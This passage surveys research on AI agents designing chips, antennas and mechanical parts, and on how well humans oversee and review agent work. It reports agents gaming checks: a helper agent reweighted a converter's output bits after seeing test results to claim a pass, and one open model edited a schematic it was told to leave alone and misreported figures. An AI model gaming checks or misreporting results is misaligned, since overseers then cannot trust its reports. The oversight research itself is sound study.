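Papers on hardware design often record human involvement better than public code repositories do, because many print the agent's instructions and list when people intervened. More of these papers also appear each year. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* found one agent system for chip design from 2023, 25 from 2024, 46 from 2025, and 43 from the first eight months of 2026.

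Most checks in hardware design are predictions, though. A test suite runs the program itself, while a circuit simulator or a stress analysis estimates how an object will behave once built.

### A processor from a 219-word request

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent system that took a small processor from a written request to a finished layout in 12 hours. All three authors work at Verkor, which sells the system.

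The agent received a 219-word document specifying a processor that runs the basic 32-bit instructions of RISC-V, an open standard, plus multiplication. Each instruction had to pass through five stages, as on an assembly line. The processor had to run at 1.6 GHz and average at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. The overall goal was the highest possible score on CoreMark, a standard speed test. The agent also had the RISC-V manuals, a compiler, free layout tools and Spike, a program that simulates a correct RISC-V processor.

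The agent wrote a design proposal, reviewed it, then coded and tested each module. It then ran the same programs on its processor and on Spike, and compared every value each wrote to memory and to registers, the small stores inside a processor. In one comparison, the third value should have gone to register 2, but the agent's processor wrote a different value to register 5. A processor fetches the next instructions before it has finished the current one, and must discard them if the current one jumps to another part of the program. This processor had executed an instruction it should have discarded, and the agent traced the fault to the logic that clears the pipeline.

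Spike is a strong check because other people wrote it, without the agent's misunderstandings. But it checks only the processor's behaviour, and only on the programs the agent runs. A processor that takes twice as many clock cycles to reach the right answer still matches Spike.

The line about cycles per instruction covered that gap. When Verkor's team left it out, the agent sometimes produced a processor that was significantly slower at jumps and at passing a result straight to the next instruction. A processor's speed is

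instructions per second = clock rate ÷ cycles per instruction

At 1.48 GHz and 1.5 cycles per instruction, the processor executes about 990 million instructions a second. One that reached the full 1.6 GHz but needed 2 cycles per instruction would execute only 800 million. With the line in place, the agent added a cycle counter to its tests and checked that the design met the target. The goal of a high CoreMark score already implied a low cycle count, but the agent apparently needed a threshold it could test.

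OpenAI found a related problem when it asked its models to make two open-source processors faster. The models scored higher when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved the existing one. OpenAI thinks this may be partly because the models could leave out features the requirements didn't mention, such as the counters engineers use to measure performance.

Verkor's processor reached 1.48 GHz, 7.5% below the requested speed. The team stopped the run after a set amount of computation, so the agent might have come closer with more. The design is fairly simple by industry standards, as Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* points out, but the run still used tens of billions of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The clock rate also assumes an academic model of a 7-nanometre manufacturing process,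 rather than one a factory offers.

Krishna and colleagues still want experienced architects to guide the system. The agent often made signals travel too far in one clock cycle and noticed only when it got the timing report. After missing a timing target, it once started to add pipeline stages instead of looking for a simpler explanation. It also reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster, as if the code ran line by line like a program instead of describing hardware. The timing tools eventually exposed these mistakes, so they wasted computation but didn't make the processor work incorrectly. They are a reason to have architects guide the work, which would save computation and improve the design, but they give little support to the view that people must check the result. According to Tom's Hardware, the team estimates that five to ten experts would still have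 to guide the system to produce a production-ready chip.

The result doesn't seem to depend on Verkor's private software. Kai-Chieh Hsu, who lists no affiliation, had an agent design a similar processor using one workstation and a consumer subscription. The processor reached 1.50 GHz on the same academic process, and 1.55 GHz after further tuning, but it runs only the basic instructions and so has no multiplier.

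### From a specification to a concept

Small RISC-V processors are a favourable test because open designs exist, and a model may have learned from them in training. Verkor's team calls this objection specious, but its next project largely avoids it. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes a new version of the system that spent 80 hours designing a circuit to compress a language model's working memory. The circuit follows a method Google had announced that March, and the team knew of no existing hardware for it.

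According to the paper, the new version largely solves the old weakness in architecture and can develop its own specifications. The requests printed in the paper only partly support this. For the memory circuit, the engineers fixed the clock rate, the target chip and the number formats, and left most of the structure to the agent. For an encryption circuit, the agent chose very different designs for two technologies, which the paper presents as interesting, but the engineers had told it that the first design would be slow in the second technology and that it should divide the slow part into many pipeline stages. For an addition to a network switch, they wrote detailed instructions on buffers, counters and the order in which data should leave.

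The agent found one serious error of its own in the memory circuit. A formula for calculating exponentials was too inaccurate in some situations, so the agent replaced it with a more precise one. Limited computing power restricted the full test to a context of 64 tokens, although the team wanted to test about 32,000, so the test may have missed errors that build up over a long text.

Krishna and colleagues name human review as the main bottleneck. Their only remedy is for designers to think through the important constraints before the agent starts. That reduces surprises in the result, but someone still has to review it.

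### An analog converter designed under three conditions

Yoshioka's converter shows how much people's input matters. Three agents, all running Claude Sonnet 5.5, separately designed the same converter in an open 130-nanometre process. The first received a cleaned-up older human design, with component proportions, design notes and floorplan pictures, but no layout files. The second received only the specification. The third received the specification and an instruction to model and test each block before combining them. All three also received area targets, a designer's comment on arranging the capacitors, and the same review questions at fixed points.

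The main requirement was a signal quality of at least 60 decibels, measured as the ratio of the signal to noise and distortion.

| | Older design supplied | Specification only | Specification and procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal quality, schematic | 65.99 dB | 61.21 dB | 66.79 dB |
| Signal quality, first layout | 57.67 dB | 52.19 dB | 53.87 dB |
| Signal quality, final layout | 63.71 dB | 59.90 dB | 61.95 dB |
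| Time to produce the first layout | 0.9 hours | 8.9 hours | 11.3 hours |
| Time from start to signoff | 18.9 hours | Not reached | 26.8 hours |
| Area | 0.036 mm² | 0.100 mm² | 0.055 mm² |
| Extra help | None | Four pieces of advice from a designer, and a stronger agent | A stronger agent |

Signoff here means the design met all the criteria in simulation. The older design made little difference to the schematic, but it saved many hours of layout work and led to a much smaller circuit. Yoshioka concludes that the older design mainly showed how to make layout decisions. Each condition had only one run, so luck may explain some of the differences.

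The run with the older design reached signoff without human intervention, meaning that nobody gave advice in response to its progress. The agent still got a lot of human knowledge from the design itself, the comment on capacitors and the review questions. For one question, it had to explain the gap between schematic and layout by changing one thing at a time, which led it to find and fix the wiring fault. Yoshioka argues that all of this knowledge could have gone into the first prompt. That is true for a familiar kind of circuit, where a designer can write the right questions before seeing the work.

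The agent given only the specification missed the target by 0.1 decibels under typical conditions and by more under others. If the factory's transistors came out slow, a conversion would take 134.5 nanoseconds when only 97.7 were available. A helper agent running Claude Opus 5.5 had shrunk the capacitors to fix this delay, but the change upset the balance between them and lowered the signal quality.

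Four times, an agent or a check passed work that was wrong:

- The extraction tool's mistake about capacitance between wires, mentioned earlier, turned 57.67 decibels into 66.99. That capacitance was the main fault in the layout, so the simulation left out the effect that was doing the damage.
- A logic block passed the comparison between layout and schematic although some of its connections were missing.
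- An exported layout file lacked the information about where to connect the circuit.
- Shortly before the deadline, the helper agent changed how the converter's output was calculated and reported a pass at 61.8 decibels.

In an ordinary converter, each bit counts for twice as much as the one below it. The helper agent instead gave each bit a weight calculated from the simulated layout, and chose this method after seeing the test results. A real chip wouldn't have those weights unless somebody added a way to calibrate it. The supervising agent rejected the method and scored the design the same way as the other two, which left it at 59.90.

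So the supervising agent caught many of the false passes, and the fixed review questions also helped. The arithmetic behind the rejected method was right, and the dispute was over whether the measurement was fair, so a separate agent can evidently make some of these judgements. But Yoshioka can list only the false passes that somebody or something caught, so the study doesn't show how many both agents missed.

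The models a team may use also limit what it can delegate. Chip factories share their process data under confidentiality agreements, so designers usually can't send it to a cloud model. Yoshioka therefore tested two open models on university servers, using six design tasks in a commercial process. Kimi K3 passed five and MiniMax M3 passed two. Neither could repair a faulty voltage regulator from a description of its symptoms. MiniMax M3 also changed a schematic it had been told to leave alone, and reported figures that didn't match the grader's measurements. A broader test of chip layout, *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026), gave eleven models 353 tasks and found a substantial gap between understanding the concepts and doing the work with real tools.

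### A satellite-navigation antenna in two hours

Radio design normally involves several specialists who use different programs. In *From Prompt to Prototype*, Heinrichs, Moschner and colleagues (2026) gave the whole job to one agent, Claude Fable 5 running in Claude Code, asking it to design a circuit board with an antenna for GPS-type signals, an amplifier and a connector. Over about two hours, the agent wrote scripts to run an electromagnetic simulator, a circuit simulator and a board-layout program, none of which the engineer operated.

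The engineer wrote the specification and the conditions for finishing, which included clean rule checks, parts in stock at two distributors, and a complete set of manufacturing files. The engineer also chose the transistor, based on experience. The only other input was two short guides to the simulators, which agents had written in earlier sessions.

The agent made several decisions an experienced engineer would recognise. It simulated the antenna on ordinary circuit-board material, found that it would radiate only 28% of the power, and switched to a more expensive material that raised this to 78%. It also read the transistor's data sheet midway, noticed that its circuit exceeded a voltage limit, and redesigned that part without being asked.

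At one point, the antenna's polarisation figure was exactly 3 decibels, the maximum allowed. The agent could have accepted that as a pass, but it investigated and found that it had been adjusting one dimension at a time and testing too few frequencies. Adjusting two dimensions together brought the figure down to 2.46 decibels.

The simulated board met every specification. The antenna's gain was 5.15 decibels against a required 3, and the amplifier added 0.77 decibels of noise against a limit of 1. Midway through the project, the engineer asked for a filter in front of the amplifier to block phone and Wi-Fi signals. With the filter included, the noise is 1.69 decibels, but the limit applied only to the amplifier and nobody had set one for the two together. The prompt had asked the agent to raise its questions at the start, but because the engineer made this change during the work, better questions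 might not have brought it out earlier.

In visual reviews, the engineer found mismatches between the layout and the simulated model. The simulation treated one junction in the amplifier as a crossing, but on the board it was T-shaped. The ends of some copper lines were round on the board and square in the simulation. An automatic check had confirmed that all 75 nodes and 18 connections matched the simulated design, but it compared only which parts were connected and not the shape of the copper, which also affects a radio signal.

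Heinrichs and colleagues call this oversight "load-bearing". They don't report how much the corrections changed the simulated performance, so the board might have met its specification without them. They also don't say how much time the engineer spent on the reviews. A program could look for faults of this kind by comparing the shapes in the layout with those in the simulation. The team could add that check in a later project so the reviewer can focus on other things.

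### Machine parts that have to carry a load

In *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, Son, Park and colleagues (2026) left all the design decisions to the agent. Their benchmark, Hephaestus-CCX, has 50 engineering briefs. The agent chooses the shape and writes the script that builds it. A fixed program called the controller then runs a finite element analysis, which divides the part into small pieces and calculates how they deform under load. The controller reports which requirements failed, and the agent revises the design.

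One brief is for the tubular frame of a single-seat off-road vehicle. The tubes must have an outside diameter of 25.4 mm, and the stress in them must stay below 246.7 megapascals. The point beside the driver's helmet may move at most 25 mm. In a rollover, the frame must carry at least 1.5 times the expected load before it buckles.

Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, made a first attempt at all 50 briefs. None of the 400 designs met every requirement. After one report from the controller, one design did, and the average share of requirements met rose by 13.4 percentage points.

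In the longest run, GPT-5.5 had up to ten attempts at each brief and spent an average of 68 minutes on it. Nine of the 50 designs met every requirement, and on average the designs met 60.5% of their requirements, compared with 38.8% in a run with two attempts. The extra attempts weren't the only cause of the improvement, since the agent also received a planning procedure, 21 rendered views of each part and, after the sixth attempt, details of how far the design missed each requirement and under which load.

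The nine passes also differ in how much engineering they involved. In five, the agent changed the structure or simplified its shape, for example by adding bracing to a steel column that was too slender. In three others, the physics was already mostly right, and the agent only corrected labels or mass data that the analysis needed. In the ninth, the agent kept a spacecraft panel's outline but modelled it as a lightweight sandwich instead of solid material, which cut its calculated mass from about 70 kg per square metre to 4.2.

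Missing labels probably account for some of the 400 failures too, so some shapes may have been sound even though none passed. Newer models would probably do better, given how far GPT-6 Astra was ahead of GPT-5.5 on *MUSE*. Still, an agent that fails 41 of 50 briefs after an hour on each isn't ready to design load-bearing parts alone. The controller's checks did prevent it from delivering those failures as finished work.

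The requirements stay fixed in Hephaestus-CCX, but real projects sometimes have to change one. *RocketAgent* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that designed the combustion chamber of a small rocket engine with 500 newtons of thrust. The agent began with the fuel mixture that gave the best performance and tried 74 designs for cooling the walls, but none met all the limits. An engineer had authorised a richer mixture in advance if the search failed, provided the chamber pressure stayed the same. The agent switched to it, recalculated everything that depended on the mixture, and found 8 workable designs among the next 70.

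RocketAgent didn't have to stop for approval, but a person had decided in advance what to give up. Left to itself, the agent might have relaxed a temperature limit to keep the performance. This arrangement works only if somebody foresees the conflict. An engineer must still approve other consequential changes, expensive simulations and the final selection. Like *DUCTILE*, RocketAgent leaves the calculations to deterministic programs.

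### From simulation to hardware

All of these results come from simulation. Heinrichs and colleagues were still waiting for their prototype to be made when they wrote, and none of the other papers reports a manufactured part. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), another survey, calls this the "Sim-to-Silicon Gap" and argues that the field lacks industrial-quality benchmarks.

Each simulation also leaves something out. Yoshioka's excluded electronic noise and the small differences between transistors that are meant to be identical. The best converter had a margin of 3.71 decibels, so its total error power could grow to 2.35 times the simulated level before the converter failed the specification. The converter designed from the specification and procedure had a margin of 1.95 decibels, which allows a factor of only 1.57. The simulations of RocketAgent's fuel injectors used water instead of the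 propellants.

Early estimates can prove far off even before a chip is made. Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, says its agents designed a processor called Frostbite with a new instruction set. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* reports that an early estimate put the design's speed at 800 MHz, but the final layout reached 500 MHz. The agents' original 141-page plan contained many physically impossible figures, and the company deleted it. Frostbite, too, exists only as a simulated design.

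Human designers also struggle to get from simulation to a working chip. In a 2026 study by Siemens and Wilson Research Group, only 5% of respondents reported success with their first manufactured version, down from 14.4% in 2024, according to WFTV's *AI agents take on coordination work in chip development*. The study's lead researcher warned against attributing the drop to a single cause. A failed first version is expensive because one set of masks, the plates a factory uses to print a chip, costs more than $30 million for a leading process, according to Krishna and colleagues. If experienced teams with mature tools usually need more than one version, a successful simulation of an agent's design is weak evidence that the chip would work the first time.

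A few designs have gone further. Architect Labs has also built an AI accelerator called Redwood on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after it is made. *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that two human architects wrote the specification and the company's system did the rest in under two weeks. Architect Labs says the first version it moved from simulation to the FPGA had no errors.

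That tests the logic, but not the speed or power of a dedicated chip. *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026) gives a measured speed for Redwood of 12.1 tokens a second on a small language model, compared with 28 for Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano. It also gives Architect Labs' projections for a manufactured version, which are 49 tokens a second and 3.4 times Nvidia's performance per watt. The projected speed is about four times the measured one, which is roughly what Redwood would gain from a clock four times as fast. The company is preparing to have the chip made.

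The strongest evidence from a finished chip comes from Jalapeño, OpenAI's own processor for running AI models. Starting in early 2025, OpenAI's engineers used the company's models to propose smaller arithmetic circuits. OpenAI estimates that these changes reduced the logic area by about 13% in one main unit and 10% in another, and reports that they worked in the manufactured chip. AMD has also included changes from OpenAI's models in a design it sent to the factory. In both cases, the models improved parts of a chip that people had planned. People remained responsible for Jalapeño's architecture, according to Tom's Hardware.

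Quilter, which sells software for laying out circuit boards, has built and run a complete computer with 843 components. Its software is built only for board layout, unlike the general coding agent that designed the antenna. SlashGear's *This AI Designed An 843-Part Computer* describes how an engineer drew the schematic, chose the parts and set the constraints before the software placed and connected the parts. Engineers then spent 38.5 hours on corrections, compared with a quoted 428 hours for doing the work without AI. Quilter says the computer started on the first attempt, and it later ran Linux.

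| Project | What people supplied | Result | What caught errors | Furthest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design Conductor | 219 words and a reference simulator | Processor layout in 12 hours, 7.5% below the requested clock rate | Comparison with Spike, timing tools | Simulation |
| Yoshioka, older design supplied | Specification, older design, fixed advice and questions | Met the specification in 18.9 hours | Supervising agent, review questions | Simulation |
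| Yoshioka, specification only | Specification, fixed advice and questions, four more pieces of advice | Missed the specification | Supervising agent, review questions | Simulation |
| Antenna | Specification, transistor, a change midway, reviews | Met the specification in about 2 hours | The agent's simulations, the engineer's reviews | Simulation |
| Hephaestus-CCX | Briefs with numerical limits | 9 of 50 passed after up to ten attempts | Stress analysis | Simulation |
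| RocketAgent | Requirements, approvals, final selection | One design passed every stage | Simulations in sequence | Simulation |
| Redwood | Specification by two architects | Working accelerator in under two weeks | The system's own tests | FPGA |
| Quilter's computer | Schematic, parts, constraints, 38.5 hours of corrections | Started at the first attempt | Engineers | Finished boards |
| Jalapeño | Architecture | Smaller arithmetic circuits | Not reported | Finished chip |

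In these projects, the designs that reached finished hardware are the ones in which people made most of the large decisions. This is probably partly because manufacture takes months and most of the projects are less than a year old. The companies also had more reason to be careful with products they were about to pay a factory to make. So the pattern doesn't show that a design made with less human input would fail.

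Manufacturing Yoshioka's three converters would be a good test. They use an open process, and researchers can share the cost of a production run with other projects. Measuring the converters alongside a human design of the same specification would show how much signal quality each loses between simulation and silicon. If the agents' designs lost no more than the human one, passing the simulations would be about as good evidence for an agent's design as for an engineer's. If they lost more, the agents had probably fitted their designs to the effects the simulator includes.

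## Whether human reviewers catch what agents get wrong

People sometimes find faults that an agent and its checks have missed. The engineer on the antenna project noticed copper shapes that didn't match the simulation, and open-source maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed their projects' tests. But these were experts who had set out to examine the work, and someone who has already approved forty changes that day may do much worse.

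### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people struggle to supervise automated systems in a 1983 paper on industrial control, *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the work they know how to automate, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare faults. Taking over requires practice, which operators no longer get because the machine does the routine work. Better automation therefore leaves operators less prepared for the failures that remain.

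Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is now happening to people who oversee AI agents. Users have to supervise an agent while pursuing their own goals, and its plans, commands and results arrive faster than anyone can read them. They cope by approving requests without much thought (approval fatigue) and by assuming that what usually works has worked again (complacency). As they do less of the work themselves, they lose the skills they need to notice mistakes. Companies may make this worse by treating approvals as a sign of success when they train later models, since training will favour confident summaries if those are what tired users approve.

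Much of the evidence for this argument comes from other fields.

| Claim | Evidence about coding agents | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising an agent overloads people | Interviews and developers' own accounts | Research on people who monitor automated systems |
| People start to take shortcuts | Interviews with developers | Experiments in which people accepted wrong advice from AI, and a study of boredom among people supervising drones |
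| They lose skill | Developers' reports of feeling distant from code they didn't write | A study of doctors who used AI in colonoscopies, and brain measurements of people who wrote essays with AI |
| Training on their approvals makes this worse | None | Studies of chatbots that flatter their users |

The research on drones and control rooms applies best to someone who watches an agent work and has to stop it in time. Reviewing a pull request is different because the code stays the same until the reviewer is ready, so a tired reviewer can come back to it the next morning. People in any field could lose skills through lack of practice, but a study of colonoscopies can't show how quickly this happens to programmers.

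Mitchell and colleagues recommend many remedies, some of which make people think before they approve, such as having them record their own view before they see the agent's. Others limit fatigue through breaks, rotation and fewer but larger batches of work to review. People would also regularly do the job without AI to preserve their skills. Companies could plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the reviewer catches, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. Mitchell and colleagues didn't test these remedies on people supervising agents, and they warn that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance.

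One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. Their reply works well for a command that deletes files, but less well for code awaiting review in a pull request.

### How developers say they oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025. Most were experienced programmers, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. They put a lot of effort into oversight before the agent started, by setting limits, agreeing on a plan and splitting the job into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent work. When they reviewed the result, they used four shortcuts:

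- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's summary of it, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know.

The shortcuts save time, but each leaves a particular kind of mistake undetected. A plan can include a unit conversion that the script then leaves out. Tests that the agent wrote can share its misreading of the request. Even reading all the code doesn't guarantee good oversight if the reader can't judge it. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

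Developers reviewed code more carefully when it had to fit into an existing system, and let agents "run wild" on prototypes. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on that developer's understanding of the code when making decisions in meetings. Corrections could add to the review work because an agent asked to fix one thing might change others, and the developer then had to read everything again.

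In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied permission requests through 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. People checked more closely when a request would write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%), or when they hadn't expected it (63.6%). Deadlines made people check less closely. One interviewee, with three hours to deliver, stopped reading the code and only tested it.

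These habits roughly match the advice to base oversight on risk, but they don't help with risks people can't see, such as a wrong load in a strength analysis.

Self-reports are also a rough guide to behaviour. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, many more than said they read the requests carefully. Approval rates aren't a good measure of fatigue either, because most requests are harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. Salerno and colleagues cite a rate of 93% for Claude Code, and Anthropic's August figure was 97%. To measure fatigue, researchers have to count the dangerous requests that people approve, as in the test of auto mode, where paid testers approved 86.4% of them.

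### Whether reviewers have become less careful

*AIDev* (2026) describes a large public dataset of pull requests that agents submitted on GitHub. Two studies used the dataset to test whether people review less carefully as they get used to agents, and reached opposite conclusions.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in the first seven months of 2025. Between the first tenth and the last tenth of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

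The researchers then looked at human-written pull requests in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved agents' changes 7.1 percentage points less often than people's. By June, they approved agents' changes about 10 points more often. Yu and colleagues conclude that reviewers had probably got used to approving agents' work, since they hadn't simply become more lenient with everyone.

Better agents could produce the same pattern. Companies updated all four of the main agents in the study during 2025, and if the code improved, reviewers had good reason to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments points to habituation, because a reviewer who trusted agents for good reasons would still inspect the code just as closely. But good code also gives a careful reviewer less to comment on, and they acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality.

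Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, used a different comparison. The study followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after they adopted agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, which on its own would look like complacency. Awan also followed 228 developers in projects where no agents were active, and estimated the effect of agents as

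change in projects with agents − change in projects without agents

Awan found that reviews changed in much the same way for developers who adopted agents and for the control developers, so something other than adoption probably explains most of the change. As a made-up example, if approvals rose from 60% to 70% in both groups, the estimated effect of adopting agents would be zero.

Some differences remained after the comparison. Developers who adopted agents wrote pull request descriptions that were 76.8% longer, and all three measures of testing improved slightly. The amount they coded stayed about the same. Awan concludes that working with agents didn't make developers put in less effort. However, agents readily write long descriptions and tests, so part of the improvement may be the agents' work.

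The control group may also include developers who used agents, because GitHub doesn't show when someone runs an agent on a laptop and submits the code under their own name. If many of the 228 did that, AI may have changed reviewing in both groups, and subtracting one change from the other would hide the effect.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that in leading open-source AI projects, human comments per line of code had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 rate on AI pull requests and 46% on others. Part of the decline could come from longer changes, since the rate halves when a reviewer writes the same number of comments on twice as much code.

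None of these studies counted the faults that reviewers missed, so they can't show whether reviewers were careless or justified in their trust. Eye-tracking experiments are slightly more informative, but their results are mixed. *AIDev* cites one in which developers who knew code was AI-written searched and checked more. Salerno and colleagues cite another in which developers looked at such code for longer but didn't review it more thoroughly overall.

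### How many faults reviewers find

A direct test gives reviewers code with known faults and counts how many they find. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built such a test from the history of 98 open-source projects. They collected 1,000 changes that had introduced a bug. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge, and people found the rest only afterwards. AI reviewers then examined each change without being told that it contained a bug.

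The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, up from 47.7% for a model released five months earlier. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers in these projects had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The human reviewers still contributed something, since they caught some bugs that the model missed.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what human reviewers and the AI could catch together. If reviewers catch half of the bugs that anyone eventually finds, the AI alone would catch 71.9% of the total. Reviewers who added the AI's findings to their own would catch their half plus 64.2% of the rest, or 82.1%.

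That assumes people review as carefully with the AI's comments as without them, but they apparently didn't in a controlled study that Yang and colleagues cite. Expert developers who received AI-written reviews focused on what the AI had raised. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. Although the study didn't test this, a team might get closer to the 82.1% if people finished their own review before opening the AI's, which is the kind of commitment that Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

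AI reviewers were weaker on large changes and on bugs that depended on code elsewhere in the project. On another 800 tasks from a company's private code, scores dropped by up to 25.5%. Scores on the open-source code may have been inflated because models had seen some of it in training, but more of the private bugs also required knowledge of the project. The AI reviewers sometimes accepted a misleading description of the change, much as developers trust an agent's plan.

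The test has two important gaps. It doesn't count false alarms, and it includes only bugs that somebody eventually found.

Some faults are invisible without specialist knowledge. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI reviewer checked short Python functions, each with one planted bug. The reviewer found all five bugs that were mistakes at the edge of a range, such as counting one item too many. In another five functions, the code broke only an industry's conventions, and detection ranged from 0% to 100%. A flat tax rate where there should have been tax bands was easy to spot from the arithmetic. But one function used the wrong method to estimate an interest rate between two known rates, and in all five runs the reviewer raised a different concern and declared the code correct. Someone who works with interest rates would probably have noticed the error,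 while a programmer from another field might not. Five bugs of each kind are too few to show how common such faults are, but the results suggest choosing reviewers who know the subject.

An AI reviewer can also find a fault and approve the code anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on fixes that looked plausible but were wrong. At one setting, the smallest model, Haiku, accepted 28 wrong fixes, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect. It may have treated the affected behaviour as outside the request. A team that merges on the verdict alone would lose those 16 findings, but a person who read the comments could act on them.

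People are also useful for sorting real faults from false alarms. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used data-transfer program. By February 2026, its developers had fixed more than a hundred problems reported by AI tools. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, Stenberg still thinks such tools need a person to filter, assess and fix what they report. Checking such reports is probably easier to do well than watching for rare faults, because each report gives the reviewer a specific claim to test.

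### What coding with an agent does to understanding

Reviewers can judge code only if they understand it, and two randomised studies suggest that using AI weakens understanding. Bodkin and colleagues describe an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI were worse at explaining the concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and on average they weren't significantly faster.

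In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand code that an agent has just written for them. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their files. The rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students did not know they would be questioned afterwards.

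The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements than those with a chatbot, but they then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on 12 questions about their own code. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical chatbot user would outscore nearly four in five agent users.

Next, everyone had to add features with only the chatbot to help. The agent users did slightly better, but they had started with better code. Once the researchers adjusted for this difference, they found that the agent users did worse. Students who pasted the task into the prompt or accepted edits automatically tended to understand the least, although less engaged students may have been more likely to work that way.

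The experiment used GPT-4.1, an old model, and a newer agent might explain its work better or write code that is easier to follow. Some of the questions tested memory, while a reviewer at work can open the file. More importantly, neither study followed experienced engineers for years. The studies show that people learn less about code they didn't write, but they don't show that engineers lose skills they already have.

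Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits as a safeguard for companies that develop advanced AI. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and question the people responsible, who would have to explain it without using AI. If nobody could explain a key part, work on that part would stop until somebody could. Nobody has yet shown that these audits reduce mistakes, but they would expose a team that had been approving work without reading it. The possibility of an audit could also make people more careful, as happened with the developer who expected questions in meetings.

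Practice on planted faults might help keep skills up. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) gave 917 programming students an AI assistant and a system that secretly replaced its correct answers with slightly faulty ones. Students tended to repair these by editing the code, but usually responded to the assistant's genuine failures by rewording the request. Many said the exercise had taught them to check AI code more carefully. But teachers had warned them to expect mistakes, and tests showed them when the code was wrong, so the study measured how well they repaired faults, not whether they would have noticed them unaided.

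### Making better use of reviewers' time

Even careful reviewers have limited hours. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) is a study of 802 developers at a company that ordered them to double their output with AI, and pull requests per developer did double. If the same people review them in the same number of hours, they have half as long for each. The share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise, which is reassuring, but that measure misses problems that nobody noticed or that developers patched instead.

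In the survey that CodeRabbit sponsored, nearly half of respondents said their teams now hand the extra reviewing to agents. Teams that want people to keep reviewing have to decide where human attention is most useful.

Smaller changes are probably easier to review. Yang and colleagues cite large studies in which human reviewers made proportionally fewer useful comments on larger changes, and so did AI reviewers. This is only a correlation, since large changes may also be harder in other ways. But splitting a job into smaller changes means more approvals, and a fault in how two pieces work together may not show up in either one.

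When checkpoints are fixed in advance, people can decide what to ask before they get tired or hear the agent's explanation. One of Yoshioka's fixed questions led an agent to the wiring fault in its layout. In an experiment cited by Salerno and colleagues, 48 people preferred confirming steps along the way to confirming everything at the end. Neither result shows how many more faults reviewers catch with checkpoints.

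Independent recomputation has a better record. The supervising agent in Yoshioka's project caught several false passes this way. A person can do the same on a small scale. In the jet engine case, an engineer could take one force of 1,000 pounds in the affected direction, convert it to 4,448 newtons, multiply by 1.04 and look for about 4,626 in the agent's file. A value of 4,448 would mean the factor was missing, and a value of 1,040 would mean the units were wrong. This check takes a couple of minutes and doesn't require reading the script. A second agent can recompute every value, but it may share the first agent's misunderstanding. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) points out that public records can't show how often agents share a misunderstanding, because the records don't identify the models or the true faults.

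The largest measured improvement came from having people review examples of what a program does instead of its code. In a small study, TiCoder, which works this way, roughly doubled the share of AI-written programs that developers judged correctly. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed were moving toward this approach. One said that people could stop looking at the code if they took full responsibility for the test cases.

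Writing rules in advance doesn't help if people still postpone the hard decisions. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and others wrote their own rules beforehand. The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. People had set most of them to "ask", and when the agent asked, they usually said yes.

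## Whether people working with agents do better than either alone

Supervising an agent takes time, and so does redoing work that goes wrong. A person working with an agent may therefore do no better than a person alone, and may do worse than the agent alone.

### When delegating a job saves time

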